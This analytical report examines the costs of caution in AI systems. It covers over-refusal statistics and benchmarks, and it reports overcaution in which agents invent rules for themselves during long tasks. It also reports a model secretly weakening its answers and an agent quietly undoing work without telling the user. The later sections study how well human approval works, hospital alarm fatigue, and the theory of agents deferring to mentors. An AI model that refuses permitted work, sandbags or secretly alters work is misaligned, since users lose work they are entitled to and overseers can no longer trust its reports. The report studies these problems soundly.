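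These rates depend on how the researchers identified refusals. The 12.2% in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) includes polite deflections and degraded answers, although the paper calls them all outright refusals. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't help", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". It would have counted a complete answer about hardening a server as a refusal if the answer mentioned that an open port "could be used for" an attack. This may have inflated the two highest rates, because good advice on hardening or malicious software often includes such warnings.

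Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35% of them, while the program had flagged 50%. It is doubtful that the program's rates are upper bounds, as the paper concludes from this check, because the program also missed some refusals. It agreed with the researchers on 80% of the answers, so it wrongly flagged 35 and missed 5. Misses matter more in the full set, where the program flagged only an eighth of the answers, compared with half in this sample. If the same error rates held throughout the full set, there would be about 189 real refusals among the flagged answers and 105 among the others. Together these make up about 12% of the full set, roughly the same share as the program flagged. Because this estimate rests on only five misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 18%.

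The study also can't show how much the refusals hurt. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result.

### Tests of unnecessary refusal

Researchers have built sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Two of the best known are XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows a typical way to score a system's replies. An AI model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count against the system.

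Current models rarely refuse prompts from the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, using prompts from ten public test sets. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts from XSTest, an older set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those from FalseReject, a newer one. A separate classifier produced about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals, so retraining the model would not remove those.

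*AOR-Bench* (June 2026) extends these tests to models that listen to audio. Gemini-2.5 had the highest average rate of unnecessary refusal, at 66.2%, and Qwen3-Omni's rate was 48.8%. Every model refused less when it also received a written description of the background, so some refusals probably came from missing context. The test also checks whether models refuse truly harmful requests, so a model can't score well by answering everything. Most models did poorly at refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

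The researchers chose these prompts to provoke refusals, so the rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary requests. If one ordinary request in 100 resembled a FalseReject prompt, a model that refused 45% of such requests would needlessly refuse about 0.45% of all ordinary requests.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 provide the fullest public record of caution in a single AI product. The company launched the model on June 9 with a wide safety margin. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers).

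Complaints began within hours. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". These complaints are consistent with the 5% figure, because it averages a biologist's sessions with those of people who never mention biology.

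The angriest reaction was to a hidden limit. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. That rate understates the harm, because an AI researcher who knew of hidden limits had reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including those Anthropic hadn't weakened. On June 10 Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible.

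On June 12, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software flaws, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how many more.

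It had also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. One of them was Opus 4.8, the model that was to answer the blocked requests. So for those flaws, accepting more false alarms added little protection, though the classifier may also have stopped more serious misuse.

There is little outside evidence on the July version. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a brief news digest, mentions a drop of about 10 points since June on a coding test called Apex Sway. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, says the model seemed worse to users because a classifier sent the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

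On August 7, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results and symptoms, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Anthropic gave no starting rate, so outsiders cannot convert the 85% into a number of requests.

Fable 5.1 followed in September with a wider margin for cybersecurity. Anthropic tested it alongside Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards for approved users. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. This is probably the clearest measurement any developer has published of the usefulness lost to caution, since the two versions differ only in their safeguards.

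Anthropic also extended the biology limits to its cheaper Opus line as those models improved. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions without switching to another model, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two categories, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity.

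### A better classifier or a looser one

The August update could have cut false alarms by making the classifier better at its job, or just by letting more through. Suppose Anthropic ran both versions on 10,000 harmless biology requests and 100 harmful ones. With invented figures, the results might be:

| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch version | 1,000 | 1 |
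| August version, if it is only looser | 150 | 10 |
| August version, if it is only better | 150 | 1 |
| August version, if it is both | 150 | 4 |

Users would see the same 85% drop in false alarms in all three cases. The cases differ only in how much the classifier misses, and Anthropic's August announcement gives no miss rate for either version. The company says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could serve good or bad ends.

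In the update, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, specified in detail which harmless uses to allow, and retrained it, which should make it more accurate. But Anthropic's diagram of the change also shows the boundary moving closer to dangerous requests, which leaves a narrower safety margin.

Much of the improvement may have been easy, because the launch version blocked almost all biology, and a question about a blood test is very different from one about growing a virus. If most of the newly allowed requests are like the blood test question, the extra caution at launch prevented little harm relative to the useful work it blocked. Anthropic had wanted to avoid a delay of weeks or months, but the update came 59 days after launch.

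Anthropic could test whether the new classifier is better by adjusting its threshold until it blocks as many harmless requests as the old one, then comparing how many harmful requests each misses. To check whether users are as safe as before, it would need the miss rates at the thresholds it actually uses. These tests need many harmful examples, because even catching 300 out of 300 would show only, with 95% confidence, that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

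Experts could also examine a sample of real requests that the old version would have blocked and the new one allows. Under the threshold rule, allowing these requests is right if the average harm they could do is smaller than the benefit users get from the better answers.

Anthropic may not want to tell attackers where its classifiers are weak, but it could publish a single miss rate without revealing that, or let outsiders check. In June, a US government testing centre examined Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards before and after the change.

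The same question applies to the November figures. If Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, as Anthropic says, the 55% drop in blocks is a real improvement. But Anthropic had also expanded the programmes that give vetted security and biology professionals access to Mythos. If the people most likely to trigger the classifiers moved to Mythos, blocks on Fable would have fallen even if the classifiers hadn't changed.

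### "Overcaution" in long tasks

An agent can also be too cautious when no classifier has blocked anything. In late November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially long machine-learning projects. Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to do this and attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes "overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*).

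In one disputed case, Jake Kozloski, who founded a dating company, said Claude had agreed to add a racial filter to its product, then removed the filter without telling him. Many people would object to such a filter, but refusing openly would have harmed Kozloski less than secretly removing it, because his company could have responded immediately.

According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has seen overcaution in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its internal work. The company advises users to ask Claude to review the rules it has made for itself and drop those it no longer needs. Anthropic has not published how often the problem occurs or how much work it ruins.

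Overcaution may not explain all the complaints. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, suggests that an agent taking too much initiative can look like a saboteur, and warns that a model's apology is not evidence of what happened. The two problems need different remedies, because an agent that invents needless limits should have fewer of them, while one that makes unrequested changes should ask more often.

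Anthropic also held back some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, leaving them at about the level of Opus 5.5's. This limit doesn't trigger a refusal or a fallback, so a user who gets a poor answer can't easily tell whether the cause was the limit, overcaution or an ordinary mistake. Anthropic has asked affected users to send their session IDs so it can examine each case.

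## How quickly does human review fail as requests pile up?

Asking a person for approval avoids some of the work lost to refusals, but critics of frequent checks predict that reviewers notice fewer dangerous requests as requests pile up. For coding agents, the most direct evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Older studies of hospitals and air traffic control also provide evidence, some of which contradicts the critics.

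### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but weren't told which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, which ran in an environment built for the study, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

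The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The remaining combinations follow from those figures:

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. If these testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

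Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But even early on, testers missed about 83%. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

Repetition may still explain some of the early misses, because a tester who has approved thousands of requests in earlier jobs may already have the habit of approving them. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. The decline within sessions may also partly reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic doesn't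 report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized.

Suppose the reviewer of the agent that proposes 1,000 actions a day catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, the reviewer stops 1.4 of them at the narrow threshold and 0.6 at the broad one. If the reviewer kept catching 17%, they would stop 1.5 and 1.7. Asking more often would therefore let more harm through, as the critics say, but neither threshold would protect the company much.

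### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and they could reasonably assume that commands in a test environment would do no damage. People working on their own projects may be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch the commands.

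Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers or auto mode wrongly blocked commands in the experiment. This matters because a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In an earlier test, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions by Anthropic's own staff, but those were different from the actions in the experiment. Anthropic reports that since mid-May, about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto have included a block. It takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

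Anthropic was also testing a product that it sells. Its engineers were more cautious in their earlier account of auto mode, which they called "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully approves every action by hand. The checker missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions in that earlier test, so a reviewer who caught more than 83% of them would have done better. The 2026 experiment suggests that few people review that well, at least when nothing of theirs is at risk.

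People did much better in a game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, where players judged an agent's commands and caught about two thirds of the threats across 40,000 plays. The game's author concedes that several prompts lacked the context needed to judge them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. That catch rate is more than four times the one Anthropic found, but the conditions were easier. Each request described the action in plain language,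 nearly two in five requests went too far, and the day ended after 18 requests. The overreach was also milder, and some approvals probably reflected taste. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the necessary actions itself and sent people the other ten requests, including all seven that went too far. A much larger share of the requests these 44 participants saw therefore deserved a refusal. They spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, perhaps only because these requests took longer to judge. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the first group, a difference small enough to be chance. Cutting requests by almost half did not produce better decisions, at least at this small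 scale.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was as serious as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity.

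These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they can't show how often either mode leads to harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto mode sessions would be harmful, and auto mode would look slightly worse. If the systems flagged 1,000 of each, the counts would be 63 and 24, and manual approval would look far worse. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to choose between these cases.

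Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live system, where mistakes are serious, may insist on approving each step, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. But auto mode sessions probably run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage. The comparison's one advantage over the experiment is that users were doing their own work. It points in the same direction as the experiment, but it is weak evidence for the size of the difference.

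### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click without reading. The rate can't establish that by itself. Suppose two people each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous:

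| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected (of 10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected (of 990) | 21 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Users reject harmless requests for many reasons, such as preferring a different command. These rejections can easily outnumber those of dangerous requests and make it hard to tell good reviewers from bad ones.

Users' settings are better evidence that they avoid reviewing requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

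*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the user approved a request that didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. We can't tell from such reports how often review fails, but they suggest that people giving up on review may be a bigger problem than people misreading requests.

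People describe their own reviewing more favorably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. More than three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. If Anthropic's testers resembled these practitioners, far more than 13.6% should have stopped a clearly dangerous command. Either the testers cared less or people overestimate how carefully they review, and probably both.

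Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) offers a possible reason. Plans and edit previews give users the most information, while the typical request is a single-line raw command. People may reject more requests when they have something to judge. But Anthropic reports no test in which it hid a dangerous step in a plan, so the 39% doesn't show how often users would catch one. Plan approval could still fail as badly as command approval when the danger is one line among twenty.

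### Hospital alarms and drug alerts

Hospitals have long worried about alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) counted 2,558,760 monitor alarms over the 31 days of March 2013, covering all 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco. Most appeared only as text, but each occupied bed still produced an average of 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

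Four nurse scientists judged 88.8% of 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms to be false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the sensors, accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too. Another patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted its limits to the patient's condition.

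Drew and colleagues measured the number of alarms but not how nurses responded, so their study can't show how many real emergencies the nurses missed. The evidence of harm comes mostly from investigations of individual deaths. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a US government primer on patient safety, cites a newspaper investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to staff failing to respond properly to alarms. It adds that few studies have measured the harm.

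Records of drug alerts include the clinician's response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, they received about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, and the typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders.

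Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians accept fewer alerts because they receive too many at once or because they become desensitised over time. The data supported only the first explanation, overload. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given one, so two additional reminders roughly halved acceptance. Repeating the same reminder for the same patient also lowered acceptance, but clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, they should respond well to a new alert and then gradually stop. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a drop, and many of those patients had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere.

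This pattern differs from the one in Anthropic's experiment, where people did worse as requests accumulated over a session. In the clinics, the number of alerts arriving at once seems to have mattered more than the total amount of work. However, the study was observational, and clinicians who receive many reminders per visit tend to have sicker patients and less time for each reminder. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't check which rejections were mistakes. A doctor is probably right to override a warning about a drug that the patient has taken safely for years.

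Other research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. In another study, experts judged whether overrides of drug warnings were appropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that appeared at the same time. But a review of many alert systems found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

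### Radiologists and air traffic controllers

Radiologists interpret images one after another, much as a reviewer works through requests. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. That means 283 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women instead of 173, whereas a tired user of a coding agent approves too much. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical 50, but one example can't show how often overload causes such errors.

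The decline of 11 percentage points in the mammogram study is close to the roughly 12 points that Anthropic measured, but it started from a much higher level. Radiologists are trained and employed to find abnormalities, whereas people who use a coding agent want to finish a program, and each request interrupts them.

The clearest evidence against the simple view that false alarms wear people down comes from air traffic control. A computer warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used records of aircraft tracks to analyse 495 of these alerts. Of these, 45% were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. The study found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more real conflicts or reacted more slowly.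 They left more alerts unanswered, but apparently not the true ones.

The controllers could tell true alerts from false ones because they were already watching the traffic, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A user who follows an agent's work closely may have the same advantage, but someone who returns to a request after an hour in a meeting doesn't.

False alerts may also do more damage when they make up a larger share of all alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false, well outside the range that Wickens and colleagues studied. A coding agent is likely to have a false-alarm rate above 90%.

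In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alarm system warned of nearby aircraft. When the system gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less but did better at the flying task. Ignoring a poor alarm can therefore be a sensible use of attention, even though people may miss the rare alarm that is real.

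### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

If overload causes the misses, removing useless alarms should lead people to respond better to the rest. Results from one hospital appear to confirm this. Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists there accepted 7% of drug alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 14% afterwards, overriding the rest.

But the same improvement could occur without anyone paying more attention. Suppose pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts, and the hospital then removes 50 that they always overrode. They would now accept 7 of 50, or 14%, while treating each remaining alert as before. Removing the alerts still saves them time. To show that it also makes patients safer, the hospital would have to compare responses to the same important alerts, or the number of patients harmed, before and after the change.

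Other attempts leave the same gap. A programme in the US Veterans Affairs health system taught primary care doctors to manage their alerts, and the number of alerts fell by what PSNet calls a small but meaningful amount. That result doesn't measure patients' health. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists several ways to reduce alert fatigue, such as ranking alerts by severity, and notes that single hospitals have shown each to be feasible.

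Alarms can also have benefits that offset their burden. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitors worn by patients. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, but 14 reported positive effects and 4 were mixed. A hospital that removes alarms to protect nurses' attention therefore has to check which ones are useful.

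### An experiment that could settle the question

Anthropic's experiment can't show why people did worse late in a session. A tester who saw the dangerous command after 50 requests had answered more requests than one who saw it early, but had also gone longer without seeing danger. Tiredness or the rarity of danger could explain the decline, and the remedies differ. Adding reviewers would reduce tiredness, while planting dangerous commands among the requests would make danger less rare.

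An experimenter could separate the two by randomly assigning reviewers to either 50 or 250 requests a day and, independently, to a batch in which either 2% or 10% of the requests are dangerous. In every group, the last request would be the same dangerous command, and the experimenter would compare how many reviewers stop it. The possible explanations predict different results:

| If the main problem is that... | 50 requests, 10% dangerous | 50 requests, 2% dangerous | 250 requests, 10% dangerous | 250 requests, 2% dangerous |
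|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers tire | High catch rate | High | Low | Low |
| People overlook rare dangers | High | Low | High | Low |
| Reviewers don't read requests or can't judge them | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Anthropic's figure of 17% for fresh testers makes the bottom row a serious possibility. If that row is right, cutting the number of requests would save people time but barely make them safer.

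The reviewers should work on protected copies of their own real projects, so that they care about the result. They should also be penalized for rejecting harmless requests, since otherwise they could reach a perfect catch rate by refusing everything. About 105 reviewers per group would be enough to distinguish a 17% catch rate from a 5% one four times out of five. All four groups together would need fewer than half as many people as Anthropic hired, so the experiment would be affordable.

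## Does the need for human help shrink with experience?

Reviewers would be overloaded only temporarily if AI systems asked for help less often as they learned. The example agent's 59 requests a day at the narrow threshold cost $118. If requests stayed at that rate, the company would pay about $29,500 every year, assuming 250 working days. If they halved every three months, it would pay about $14,750 in total, however long it ran the agent.

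Researchers have proved that an AI's requests for human help can become rare under certain conditions. It is harder to tell whether this happens in practice, because the companies with the best data keep most of it secret.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human expert. The agent starts with a list of theories about how the world works and updates its belief in each one as it gains experience. To plan, it takes the most likely theories until they cover a share *β* of its belief, say 95%. It then judges each plan by the theory under which that plan does worst, and picks the plan that scores best.

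The agent decides whether to defer by comparing its estimate of how well the mentor would do with its own worst case. It defers if the gap between them exceeds a random margin. In one of the paper's examples, the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent values the mentor's plan at 0.8 and its own worst case at 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and the agent defers 25% of the time. Once experience has ruled out the most pessimistic theories and the gap has shrunk to 0.02, it defers 1% of the time.

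Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of deferring tends to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also limit the chance that the agent ever becomes the first to cause some disaster. That chance is at most

(1 − *β*)/*w*,

where *w* is the agent's initial belief in a world that matches the real one until the disaster happens and gives no reward afterwards. If *w* is 0.1%, setting *β* to 99.999% keeps the chance below 1%. The designers don't even have to describe the disaster in advance.

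However, the agent could keep asking for help forever even if its chance of asking at each step tends to zero. If the chance at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the agent would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 steps and 2,000 times in its first million. Cohen and Hutter prove nothing about how fast the chance falls, and no computer could run their agent except in very simple worlds.

### A limit on the number of requests

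In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) limit the number of times an agent asks a mentor for help. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe. The agent can't observe that chance, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

Their first result is that, in general, an agent whose requests for help become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. For example, a road might have thousands of stretches, with a separate coin toss deciding whether the left or right side of each is safe. The agent can't use an answer about one stretch to predict the next. If there are many more stretches than requests, the agent has to guess on most of them, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

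The agent can do better if similar situations have similar answers. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. It means that using the mentor's answer from a situation at distance *D* adds at most *L* × *D* to the chance of catastrophe, for some fixed number *L*. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn. Their agent mostly follows a standard learning method, but it asks the mentor whenever a situation is too far from the relevant ones the mentor has already answered. Over a long enough run, it avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.

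The number of requests in *T* steps then grows no faster than roughly *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features needed to describe a situation. This is slower than *T*, so the share of steps with a request falls, but the fall can be extremely slow:

| Features | Requests grow at most as | Increase in steps needed to halve the limit on the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* to the power 0.83 | 64 times |
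| 2 | *T* to the power 0.90 | 1,024 times |
| 5 | *T* to the power 0.95 | about 4 million times |
| 10 | *T* to the power 0.98 | about 4 trillion times |

(The table leaves out a logarithmic factor, which makes the fall slightly slower still.)

A street scene has far more than ten features. But these are worst-case guarantees, and a real system could learn much faster, partly because it starts with training data and this agent starts with none. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that initial data could improve the limits significantly. They also extend the result to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they meet later, and that must do useful work as well as avoid disaster.

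The total number of requests for help can rise even as the share of steps that prompt one falls. With one feature, 64 times as many steps could bring 32 times as many requests. A company that expands quickly may therefore need more reviewers every year, even though its system is learning.

### Changing worlds and unreliable mentors

A system that moves into new territory has more to ask about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove an upper limit on an agent's requests for help, and one part of that limit grows with the spread of situations the agent meets. If the spread doubles, that part grows fourfold when two features describe each situation and about a thousandfold when ten do. A robotaxi company that expands from sunny cities to snowy ones should expect its cars' requests for help to rise again.

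The problem is worse when the right answer changes but the situation looks the same. Suppose a city reverses the priority at a junction. The junction still resembles hundreds that the mentor has already advised on, so the agent applies the old answer without asking. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the mentor follows a fixed rule. Cohen and Hutter's agent can cope with change only if its initial theories included the true pattern of change.

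Both versions of the mentor proof also need a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. The 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. An agent with an imperfect detector may stop asking for help because it wrongly classifies every new situation as familiar.

The mentor's reliability matters just as much, because the guarantees only compare the agent with the mentor. A mentor who avoids catastrophe 99.99% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and an agent that matches this mentor is no safer. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding applications where no mentor is almost always safe. A tired reviewer also breaks the assumptions, because their answer depends on how many requests came before. An agent that learns from a wrong answer can repeat it in every similar situation without asking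 again.

### How much help Waymo's cars need

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at a time for its 3,000 cars, and each week the fleet drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. The workers put in about 11,760 hours a week (70 workers × 168 hours), so the fleet drove about 340 miles and gave about 34 rides per worker-hour.

Asking people for help is, on average, a minor expense for Waymo. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote help adds about 88 cents to the cost of a ride. About half of the workers are in the Philippines, and if those workers cost $10 an hour, the figure falls to 59 cents. Both figures include time spent on other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean or dealing with the police after a crash.

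The fleet of 3,000 includes cars that are parked or charging. At an average speed of 15 miles an hour, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have about 1,600 cars moving at any time, or 23 for each worker.

These figures don't show how often the cars ask for help. If each answer takes 30 seconds and workers are busy half the time, each worker answers 60 requests an hour, or one for every 6 miles driven. If they are busy 5% of the time, the rate is one for every 57 miles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies for their actual rates. All seven refused, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. His office published the companies' replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a driverless truck company. In its letter in that file, Waymo calls its rate a trade secret.

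Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile. This supports the view that caution creates extra work mainly at the start, but without figures nobody outside the company can check the claim. Waymo also said that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a worker answers, which suggests that having cars wait a few seconds before sending a request would be an easy way to cut the number.

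Fewer requests for help per mile could also mean that Waymo raised the threshold for asking, just as Anthropic may have cut Fable 5's fallbacks partly by loosening its classifier. To show that the cars had learned, Waymo would have to publish both requests and driving errors for the same kinds of streets. Waymo's fleet also grew by half between February and November 2026, so if each car drove as much as before, requests per mile would have had to fall by a third to keep the total number of requests steady.

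### When every car is unsure at once

The backlog of requests that held up Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, probably involved little work in total. If each of the roughly 7,000 dark signals they crossed had led to a 30-second request, answering them all would have taken about 58 hours, around 3% of the work 70 workers provide in a day. So the backlog must have come mainly from too many requests arriving at once, unless the requests took far longer than 30 seconds or few workers were on duty and qualified to answer them.

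The same number of requests can cause much longer delays if they arrive together. If 500 cars ask for help at different moments over an hour, 70 workers who need 30 seconds per answer are busy for 6% of that hour. If all 500 ask in the same minute, the last car waits about three and a half minutes, and traffic builds up behind it. A blackout bunches requests because it gives every car in the area the same reason to ask for help. A flood or a faulty software update could do the same.

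Experience may even make a company more vulnerable to such surges. As its cars learn, everyday requests disappear first, which gives the company a reason to employ fewer workers. If Waymo's routine requests fell by 90% and it cut its staff in proportion, seven workers would need about 36 minutes to answer those 500 cars. To avoid such delays, the company would have to staff for the worst hour of the year or make sure that its cars can manage without an answer.

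After the blackout, Waymo took the second course. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is partly real learning, because information about a power cut helps a car interpret a dark signal. But it may also mean accepting more risk at each junction, and Waymo's account doesn't include accident rates from before or after the change.

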